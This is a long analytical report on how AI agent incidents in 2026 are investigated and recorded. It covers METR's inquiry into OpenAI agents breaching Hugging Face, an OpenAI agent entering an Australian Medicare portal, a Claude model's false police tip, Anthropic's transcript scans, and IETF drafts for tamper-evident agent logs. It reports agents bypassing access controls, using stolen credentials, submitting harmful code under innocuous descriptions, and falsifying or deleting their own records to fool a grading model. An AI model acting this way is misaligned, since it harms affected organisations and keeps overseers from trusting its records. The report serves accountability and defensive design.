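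The investigators learned only on their third visit, from the fuller collection, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also found that they had mistaken a leading agent's name for that of a project phase. A report based on the first two deliveries would have been wrong on points that no reader could have checked.

### Testing whether the record was complete

On the third visit, the investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages from 7 to 13 July. An AI model searched the transcripts for the exact point where an agent wrote each message.

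It found that point for 93 messages. For six more, it identified an agent in the collection as the probable or certain author but could not find the action, and for one message it found no author. METR's breakdown of the six lists seven cases, an error that hardly affects the result. The investigators concluded that agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the collection captured only a bit over 90% of that activity. The second figure is lower because a transcript in the collection can be missing parts.

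A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 97% for 93 successes, and about 95% to nearly 100% for 99 successes. The test also measures only what passed through the main board. Agents exchanged some files through other services, and the largest delivery contained only agents whose transcripts mentioned the board, so the comparison could entirely miss an agent that joined the attack without using it. The investigators believe such activity was a small minority.

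Much of the missing material was lost when the agents' working environments restarted, wiping recent entries from their transcripts. Using a separate method, the investigators estimated that this removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board. In the sample, one agent sent two messages during such a lost period. The restart also reset the agent's memory, and in its later reasoning it remarked on messages that it did not remember sending. The board was stored separately and still had them, which revealed a gap that the transcript alone did not show.

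The board did not verify who wrote its messages. Agents signed with names they made up, and the investigators could confirm a message's origin only by finding the point in a transcript where it was written. On 13 July, some agents began to attach cryptographic signatures. Nineteen identities published keys, and by the end of that day they had signed 429 messages, well under 1% of the board's traffic.

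### Transcripts without times

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. By contrast, a default OpenTelemetry trace records times but no text.

The investigators needed the times of the agents' actions to work out which agent had acted first and which had copied others. They searched for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example in a web server's reply, and used these to estimate the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. The estimates were also within a few minutes of the exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions.

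The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the ones hidden for the test therefore had others close by. Where known times are sparse, and near the start or end of a run, an estimate can be hours off. The worst error in the test was about nine hours. METR treats the overall sequence as reliable but is careful about claims that one agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified entries before the agent whose method spread across the board, and the investigators say wrong times may explain this.

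A five-minute resolution could be far too coarse for a dispute between companies. Hugging Face's logs had exact times, which make it possible to precisely time actions that appear in both records, but not those that took place wholly inside OpenAI.

### Records that the agents altered

METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. It expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its automated search missed several cases that it discovered by other means. The cases it found were small tests and easy to recognise. It looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but it could not rule out that some tampering had succeeded and left no trace. It doubts this, mainly because it would expect to see intermediate cases between crude tests and perfect concealment.

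The agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool a model that they believed would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, but their search relied on an AI model and could have overlooked stronger ones.

Many agents also tried to delete or rewrite log entries, usually to remove evidence that they had obtained an answer illegitimately. The investigators saw no agent succeed by 13 July. OpenAI did not rely on the log files within the agents' reach, because a separate mechanism recorded the transcripts. Some agents realised this, and one wrote that the file it could edit was "Not source of truth."

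That separation protected the history of the runs but did not ensure that new entries were accurate. Tamper-evident storage would have the same limit, because it reveals only changes made after an entry is written. Detecting a false entry requires another record that the agent does not control, such as the log of the system it claims to have acted on. METR relied mainly on two datasets, both from OpenAI's systems.

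Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI exported it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators think significant changes are unlikely, since agents had little reason to delete messages and had failed when they tried earlier. But the investigators could not check, because the transcripts from 14 to 19 July were outside their scope.

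### AI models as readers of the evidence

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents searched the transcripts for types of behaviour, rated what they found, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could.

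Safety filters interfered with the investigators' analysis, as they had with Hugging Face's. Hugging Face had to find another model, but OpenAI gave the investigators access without the filters. The investigators call this access crucial, and it made them dependent on the company whose agents they were investigating.

The reading agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. The first reading agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second reading agent suggested that the first had overstated the concern because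 other agents had approved the action.

GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the intrusion, powering about 5% of the agents involved by METR's estimate. METR noticed no case of the model misleading the investigators but cannot rule it out. The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an unaided inquiry on this schedule would have been infeasible. Their counts of clearly defined things, such as messages or participants, therefore deserve more trust than their descriptions of what the agents were like.

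### Who controlled the access

The investigators praised OpenAI for bringing them in while its own inquiry was still under way. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations. They took no payment other than credits.

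OpenAI also had a great deal of control over the inquiry, and the report's description of the terms supports the objection that the company under investigation set the limits. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the later attacks on its own infrastructure. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI had investigated it well. The investigators could request data but had no direct access to the systems that held it.

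OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some context about how the main model was trained and used. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

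That statement is useful because readers learn from it that material was redacted and what the investigators think of the redactions, but they must still trust people who had reasons to keep the relationship good. METR concedes in a footnote that its work depends on strong relationships with AI companies, that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after an incident, and that these considerations affected its decisions about drafting and redaction. It still stands by its conclusions.

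Both views of the access have merit, and the test on 100 messages helps to weigh them. The investigators showed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was badly incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied most of what was missing. Outsiders who could only read what they were given would not have got that far. But the correction depended on OpenAI's cooperation, since no rule would have obliged it to make the third delivery.

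### What the records settle and what they leave open

| Question | What the records support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agents entered Hugging Face? | OpenAI's; about 95% ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether a small share of activity came from other models |
| How many took part? | About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board | Agents that stayed off the board |
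| Did they recognise that the attack was outside their task? | Many wrote so in their reasoning, and the searches found none that alerted a person | How often agents had doubts that they did not write down |
| Why did they do it? | Mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked | How training produced this behaviour |
| What did they take? | Five customer datasets, by Hugging Face's account, and four private code repositories, by OpenAI's | Independent confirmation, since the extent of the breach was outside METR's scope |

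Hugging Face and METR drew different conclusions about the agents' motive because they relied on different records. Hugging Face saw which files the agents sought and reasonably inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test. The transcripts suggest that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, since many could already produce the answers they needed but feared that it would reject them. METR relied on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what drove them. However, the agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not read this reasoning, which makes it somewhat less likely that they wrote it to deceive.

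Nobody outside OpenAI can test such explanations by replay. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so the investigators could not question it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either. Rerunning the same agents without the message board might show whether other agents' invitations drew them into the attack. Investigators have only the original transcripts and a model that played a small part in the incident.

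Looking for the one agent that caused the intrusion may also be a mistake. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them to the board. The next morning, it found the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, another agent reproduced it, and hundreds joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Because so many agents were searching for the same thing, blocking any one of them might only have delayed the intrusion.

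Responsibility for the incident therefore depends more on people's decisions, which are less well documented in public. OpenAI reports that on-call staff let an evaluation continue on 27 June and that evaluations resumed on 7 July, and it acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents in training and testing. The dates the investigators were given included the warnings of late June and early July, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later, and their questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. Any judgment about whether OpenAI should have stopped the runs before 11 July relies on its own account of what its staff knew.

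A prosecutor, unlike METR and Redwood, could demand the internal messages behind those decisions. Schneier on Security asked in August why the United States was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compared the case with the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped its maker's control. A charge might depend on what OpenAI's staff intended, and their agents' transcripts are poor evidence of that.

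## The Medicare portal breach and Anthropic's review of past runs

Hugging Face knew it had an intruder before it knew whose agents were responsible. In two other cases from the summer of 2026, the owners of the affected websites found out about the agent only when an AI company reviewed its old runs and contacted them.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching health spending bypassed access controls that had stopped it on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reported that it also wrote files to an internal server.

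OpenAI said the agent was taking part in an internal evaluation. The company found the run in August during a wider review of its agents' activity, begun partly because of the Hugging Face intrusion. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), a Japanese report that draws on the technology site BetaNews, dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI sent its notice on 10 September to a public mailbox for researchers reporting security weaknesses. Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, reported the matter to the government's cybersecurity centre on 15 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September.

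The notice came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI says it did not know about the run for the first 54 days. It then knew for 30 days before it wrote to the Australian authorities, and the statements quoted in the press do not explain why. On 1 September, during those 30 days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News. It is unclear whether Altman knew of it by then. The choice of mailbox probably slowed the news further, but Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal later delays in Canberra too.

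The September statements describe what the agent did, but not what the portal's logs contained. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The logs may have contained signs of it that nobody noticed, in which case the government would need better monitoring. If the portal never recorded the relevant requests, it would need better logging.

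OpenAI said its review "found no evidence of patient records being accessed", and that the agent had reached only aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The government also reported no evidence of access to patient data, but its statement adds little to OpenAI's if it relied on OpenAI's account instead of checking its own logs. Officials said the portal mainly holds spending statistics, not patients' records, which is better evidence that no patient data was accessed. The extent of the breach was still uncertain in September, when investigators were examining whether the agent had touched three other systems: a national health statistics body, a state crime statistics bureau and a state health department.

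### The tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders and submitted a tip. The tip described a sighting of someone "matching the description", but the page described no suspect, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

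The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. At least part of the fault lay with the people who wrote the instructions. Nobody could have learned this from the tip alone. Anthropic also said the transcript suggested that the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. A detective with only the tip would reasonably have concluded that a person was lying to the police.

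The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached investigators, and officials did not explain why it had gone to spam. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. Anthropic told the police it had ended the test and added a validation step to future tests.

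| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police site |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 18 June | 18 July |
| Operator found the run | 11 August | 28 September |
| Operator told the affected party | 10 September | 7 October |
| Days from action to discovery | 54 | 72 |
| Days from discovery to notice | 30 | 9 |

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened. This matters for notice rules because an operator can report only what it has found. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that on 9 October the Trump administration began requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. EU law also requires some AI providers to report incidents. A strict reporting duty could have shortened the 30-day delay in Australia, but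 not the 72-day delay in Philadelphia unless it also required operators to search their records promptly.

However, the harm to the affected party starts when the agent acts. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have misdirected a murder inquiry for 81 days. Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late, since many organisations delete detailed access logs after a set period.

### Searching old transcripts

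Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the conduct into four categories: submitting sensitive forms when Claude should not have, running commands on a server through a software flaw, reaching data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases "identified to date" in these categories had minimal real-world impact.

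Anthropic had been widening its search since July, when it was looking for more serious incidents. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and says it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts from evaluations in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic published them on 30 July.

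That review used what the company calls an agentic search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for more than six months.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from its security testing team, many other evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents started by other agents). The first stage of the search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

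Finding four known cases shows that the scan can detect incidents like the ones its designers had in mind, but not how many incidents of other kinds it would miss. METR could measure the gaps in OpenAI's collection because it could sample from a separate record, the agents' message board. The equivalent record of visits to outside websites is the websites' own logs, which belong to other organisations.

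The model submitted the false tip in July, but Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, after it had reported the results of the large scan. The run may not have been among the 481 million transcripts, or the scan may have missed it because it did not resemble a break-in. An agent that is supposed to browse the web will always show signs of internet access, so the first-stage filter cannot separate its good runs from its bad ones, and a reader has to judge what the agent did on each page. A search of evaluations and internal use also leaves out Claude's work for customers.

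AI monitors can also misjudge conduct. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed one of the four incidents. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

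They changed their minds partly because they replayed Claude Mythos 5's run with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The organisations the model had attacked could not have run this experiment, because it requires both the transcript and the model. METR will do its own investigation under an initial eight-week agreement that gives it transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. These terms are broader than those it had at OpenAI.

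Searching faster would shorten the delay before discovery. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment while the agent runs, blocks the action and alerts a person. The classifier would probably not have stopped the tip, because the agent had permission to use the web. The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which would have prevented the tip.

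### What a website can learn from its own logs

A web server usually records the time of each request, the network address it came from, the page requested and whether the request succeeded. It often also stores the "user agent", a line of text in which the visiting software describes itself. If the visitor fills in a form, the website keeps the contents.

The website owner's records can be good evidence of what happened on the site. The police had the full text of the tip and the time it arrived, to the minute. The Medicare portal's logs might have contained refused requests followed by successful ones for non-public files, which would have been enough to reveal a breach. Only the website's owner can establish some of the consequences. Anthropic's transcript could show that the model had submitted the form, but only the police could say that nobody had acted on the tip.

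A website's logs are much weaker evidence of who the visitor was. The network address may belong to a cloud provider with many thousands of customers, and the visitor can put any text in the user-agent line. An agent using an ordinary browser may look like a person. The logs also don't contain the agent's instructions, its model or the other websites it visited. In Nian and colleagues' terms, the action can be recoverable while responsibility for it is not.

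### An identifier sent with each request

Operators could fill part of this gap by attaching an identifier to every request their agents make, with the operator's name, a run number and an address for complaints. With this identifier, the police could have seen that the tip came from an Anthropic test and written to the company the next morning. Anthropic could then have used the run number to open the right transcript instead of searching millions.

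If OpenAI's agents had carried an identifier, the four Australian bodies could have searched their logs for OpenAI's name instead of waiting for OpenAI to work out where its agents had been. An identifier could also prevent some incidents. For example, a police website could refuse tips from visitors that identify themselves as agents, which would have blocked the false tip even though the instructions allowed it.

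The `traceparent` header would not serve this purpose, because it does not name the operator. A new identifier would have drawbacks too. Websites might treat declared agents differently from people, which would make an operator's tests less realistic. An agent acting for a customer would need a different identifier for every run, so that websites could not use it to track the customer. An identifier also helps only if a person or program checks for it, and Services Australia might have overlooked a labelled request as easily as an unlabelled one.

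### Agents that don't identify themselves

A more basic objection is that an agent willing to work around a restriction may also remove its label or invent a false one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used made-up names. A website should trust an identifier written by the agent itself about as much as a name typed into a form.

Operators can answer part of this objection by attaching the identifier outside the agent's reach, for example in a gateway meant to carry all of its traffic. A similar separation protected OpenAI's transcripts from its agents. But an agent can still send traffic that bypasses the gateway. A gateway at OpenAI would not have labelled anything its agents sent to Hugging Face from the outside sandbox.

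Anthropic's four incidents show that labelling can also fail when the agent is honest. Anthropic says it found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in them. The models reached the internet through a misconfiguration nobody had noticed, and an operator is unlikely to have set up labelling on a connection it does not know exists.

Identifiers would therefore work best for agents that overstep while using their normal connection, without trying to hide. The false tip fits that description, and so do many of the October cases, most of which Anthropic attributes to "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Identifiers would help least in the most serious cases. A missing identifier would also prove little, because the request could come from a person, a careless operator or an agent that had escaped its controls. A website could turn away every unlabelled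 visitor, but that would exclude people too, which a police force that wants anonymous tips could hardly do.

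## The IETF drafts for signed agent records

An identifier on each request would show a website whose agent had visited, but the website would have to rely on the operator's account of the rest of the run. Several engineers have proposed formats that would let outsiders check whether an agent's record has been changed. They submitted these to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

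### Drafts, not standards

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. An individual draft represents only its authors' views, because no IETF working group has adopted it. It expires after at most six months unless the authors renew it, and the IETF asks others to cite it only as "work in progress".

By autumn 2026 there were at least eight individual drafts on recording what agents do. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording an agent's whole session. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes registering records of single consequential actions with an outside custodian. Under the design in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), every participant in a transaction writes its own record.

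| Draft | Latest version | Expires | Status sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | 01, 31 August 2026 | Early March 2027 | Standard |
| Emirdag | 00, 13 April 2026 | 15 October 2026 (now past) | Informational |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | 01, 7 September 2026 | 11 March 2027 | Informational |

An informational document does not become a standard even if the IETF publishes it. An attempt to form a working group on the subject has also failed so far. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to form one, with Kühlewind, Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle as proponents. The request's public history lists a refusal on 6 July but no reason.

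### Hash chains, signatures and Merkle trees

All three drafts rely on a few older tools. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The drafts most often use SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash and is designed to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it, so changing one entry changes every later hash.

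A toy function shows the effect. It multiplies the previous link by 10, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose Firm A's log in the 500-unit case contains a stock figure of 40, an order for 500 and a confirmation of 500.

| Entry | Number | Original link | Link if Firm A changes the order to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock lookup | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Order | 500 | 27 | 62 |
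| Confirmation | 500 | 91 | 53 |

If Firm A changes the order but leaves the old links in place, anyone who recalculates them gets 62 instead of 27. If Firm A recalculates every link, the new chain is consistent, and only someone who kept the old final link, 91, can tell that it isn't the original. The toy function is easy to cheat because it has only 97 possible results, and an order for 403 units also gives 27. SHA-256 has 2<sup>256</sup> possible results.

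A digital signature ties a record to a key. Firm A signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the record's exact bytes. Once Firm B holds a signed entry for 500 units, Firm A cannot plausibly claim that it signed one for 50. But a signature does not stop Firm A from rewriting its own log, because Firm A can recalculate the chain and sign it again. Birkholz and colleagues note that a signer can also claim that someone stole the key, or dispute when the signing took place.

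An outsider can guard against this by keeping a checkpoint, such as the latest link. If Firm B or a neutral service holds 91, Firm A cannot substitute a chain that ends in 53 without being detected. In IETF's *Agent Record* (2026), another individual draft, an independent witness countersigns the checkpoints and publishes the countersignatures where the log's keeper cannot change them. A checkpoint protects only what the log already contained, so Firm A could still have altered an entry before the outsider received the checkpoint.

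To check an early entry against the latest link of a plain chain, Firm B would need every link in between. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of results, until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries it looks like this:

```
              root
            /      \
         h12        h34
        /   \      /   \
      h1     h2  h3     h4
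```

To prove that the order is entry 2, Firm A sends Firm B the entry together with h1 and h34. Firm B hashes the entry to get h2, combines it with h1 to get h12, combines that with h34, and compares the result with the root in its checkpoint. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 2<sup>20</sup> entries (about a million) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Firm B can confirm that the order is in the log without seeing any other supplier's prices, but it cannot tell from the proof whether Firm A left another order out.

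### A format for the whole session

In the February version of their draft, Birkholz and colleagues define a record with a session ID, the model and its provider, and an ordered list of entries. An entry can be a message, a tool call, a tool's result, a piece of the model's reasoning, or a system event such as a change of permissions. A tool-call entry must include the arguments, which a default OpenTelemetry span leaves out. Firm A's order might look like this, with invented values:

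```
{ "type": "tool-call",
  "name": "place_order",
  "input": { "part": "P-17", "quantity": 50 },
  "call-id": "c3" }
```

Timestamps are optional, as is the `call-id` that links a call to its result. The format suits coding agents best. It has fields for the code repository and for the lines of a file that an agent wrote, but no dedicated field for the person who approved a purchase. Operators may add their own fields. One of the format's aims is to give the logs of different companies' agents a common form. A separate field names the tool that made the record, because the tool's version can affect how the logs are translated into that form.

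The operator then seals the record in a signed envelope. Birkholz and colleagues only require the operator to sign when the session ends or at defined checkpoints. If Firm A's purchasing agent ran for a week and Firm A signed once at the end, anyone with access could have edited the record before then without detection.

A valid signature shows who produced a record, but Birkholz and colleagues state that it does not guarantee that the contents are true. If Firm A's software sent 500 and logged 50, the signed record would pass every check. Signing the transcripts of the Hugging Face intrusion would likewise have preserved the agents' false entries along with the genuine ones. But when Birkholz and colleagues pitched the format to the IETF, they promised cryptographic proof that the recorded behaviour was the actual behaviour. Slides for a later meeting, IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations*,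 more accurately describe a signature as proof of the signer, "not the truth of the contents".

### Registration with an outside custodian

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF working group's design for registers of signed statements. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its rules, adds it to an append-only log, and returns a signed receipt. Anyone who later relies on the statement can check the signatures on the statement and the receipt. The service must also show everyone the same history. The agent drafts cite the SCITT architecture as a draft.

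Emirdag, of the company VERIDIC, applies this design to agents. The operator is the issuer, and the transparency service is an "evidence custodian" with no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. The operator must create one record for each "material action", which includes moving money, changing a legal obligation, reading regulated data, and committing another system to something hard to undo. Firm A's order qualifies because it creates a contract.

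The record identifies the agent, the operator and the signing key, and gives the time of the action. It also contains hashes of the agent's input, the outcome, and each tool call's input and output. The chain of delegation and the permissions in force are optional. Emirdag calculates the links as follows, where `||` joins two values end to end:

```
content_hash = SHA-256(record)
chain_hash   = SHA-256(content_hash || prev_chain_hash || time || agent_id)
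```

Because each link covers the time and the agent's ID, an outsider can check who acted and when without opening the record. The full check has four steps:

1. Hash the record and compare the result with `content_hash`.
2. Recalculate `chain_hash` and compare.
3. Check the operator's signature.
4. Check that the record's number is one higher than the previous record's.

The custodian must reject any record that the operator captured more than 300 seconds before submitting it. Firm A could still backdate an action without breaking this rule, by submitting a new record a week after the order with a current capture time and an action time from the week before. But the custodian puts its own admission time on the receipt, so Firm B would see the delay.

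The custodian holds hashes and, if the operator chooses, short summaries. To settle whether the order was for 50 or 500, Firm A would have to keep the original order and produce it. Firm B could then check that the text matched the hash. If Firm A had deleted the text or refused to show it, the record would prove only that Firm A's agent took some action at that moment.

### Actions that never reach the log

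Emirdag relies on the record numbers to make omissions detectable. If record 41 follows record 39, record 40 is missing, and Emirdag argues that such a gap would reveal suppression even if an attacker controlled the software that captures the actions.

The argument holds only for a record that received a number before it disappeared. If the attacker stops an action from reaching the log, the next action takes the next number and there is no gap. Emirdag also allows the custodian to assign numbers as records arrive, in which case records that never arrive can't leave a gap.

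Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their recorder catches every action, and they suggest remote attestation as a partial answer. Protected hardware would sign a statement of which program is running, so an outsider could check that the software feeding the recorder was an unmodified, published version. This would make the recorder harder to disable, but they have not built the attestation.

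### A record from each participant

Another way to find a missing action is to compare the log with someone else's. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

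Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want each participant to record its own part. The records cover conversations and approvals, actions, delegations of authority, and changes in permission. Applied to the order for 500 units, the division would look like this:

| Who writes the record | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| The software that Firm A's manager uses | The manager's request and approval |
| Firm A's agent | Any handover from the planning agent; the request to Firm C |
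| Firm C | The request as it arrived |
| Firm B | The order as it arrived |

The records share an "audit context" that travels with each request. It contains a trace identifier, a reference to the previous event, the acting agent and the person or firm it acts for. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose extending W3C's trace context to carry this information because it has no fields for identity or authority. A service such as Firm C's must record the request it observed, not the agent's description of it, which is similar to how Figuera's proposed receipts work.

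If Firm A's and Firm C's records both contained 50 and Firm B's contained 500, the conversion would have happened at Firm C. This inference requires the records to include the quantity. The draft's sample action record has fields for the service and the operation but none for arguments such as the quantity. The field names are placeholders, and the draft lists the formats as work still to do, so a later version may add one.

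An independent auditing service then signs the records and registers the consequential ones with a transparency service. The September version also describes an arrangement without a third party, where each agent keeps its own store and sends its records to the agent it is dealing with. Firm B would then have Firm A's record from the day of the order. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in each operator than an outside store would.

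Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that the design does not work if a service refuses to record what happened at its boundary or if all the operators collude. The design also requires firms to pass identifiers to one another, which goes against current security advice. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that the context could reveal the size and structure of a firm's workflow and who took part in it, and they suggest replacing the chain of participants with an opaque identifier at the firm's boundary.

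Two narrower drafts would fit the order well. *Bilateral Agent Attestation* (Mih, 2026) has both parties sign one shared record, which they can consult later instead of comparing two private logs. If that record had to state the unit of quantity, Firm A might have noticed the packs of ten before anything shipped. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) ties a permit to the exact bytes of the request it allows, so a permit for 50 units would not cover a request for 500. The permit would not help if the agent had correctly requested 50 and Firm C had misread the unit.

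### The Agent Flight Recorder

The drafts contain no measurements. Bindschaedler and colleagues built and tested the Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code that uses the same tools as the drafts. It stores what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also stores the sources the agent had read, the versions of the code, and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

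The recorder groups events into batches of 100, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and hashes the root together with the previous batch's hash. It then writes the resulting 32-byte hash to a public blockchain as an outside checkpoint. Bindschaedler and colleagues added these layers one at a time to see what each contributed, then tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. In one attack, called a fork, the operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people.

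| Recorder | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| With structured fields | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain checkpoints | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the last event, because no later entry depended on it. Only the outside checkpoint exposed a fork. There were no false alarms. These rates mainly confirm that the code implements the cryptography correctly, since a changed record will always fail to match a correct hash. They don't measure how the system would fare against an attacker who steals keys or keeps events out of the recorder.

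The full system took about 27 microseconds longer per event than a plain log, far less time than a tool call that contacts another server takes. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder signs a blockchain transaction after every hundredth event. Most of the workload was synthetic, but the researchers also replayed 38 events from five real runs of SWE-Agent, and the recorder added about 14 microseconds at the median.

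The structured fields also made searching easier. In one planted incident, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the recorder's fields returned just that one. The researchers planted the incident and wrote the queries themselves, so investigators of a real incident might see a smaller advantage.

### Cost

Signed records therefore take little computing, and the other requirements are a larger burden. Emirdag requires operators to keep their signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware, and an agent that takes several actions at once has to queue them, because each record needs the previous record's hash. The operator also has to store the original texts and pay the custodian, and no draft estimates what this would cost. Kühlewind and Birkholz limit the burden by registering only consequential records.

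Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the cost of blockchain checkpoints from computation measured on a test network and assumed prices. With batches of 100 events, recording 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Smaller batches cost more but give an attacker less time to alter events before the next checkpoint. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds, while a batch of ten leaves up to ten seconds and raises the cheaper network's cost to $22.95.

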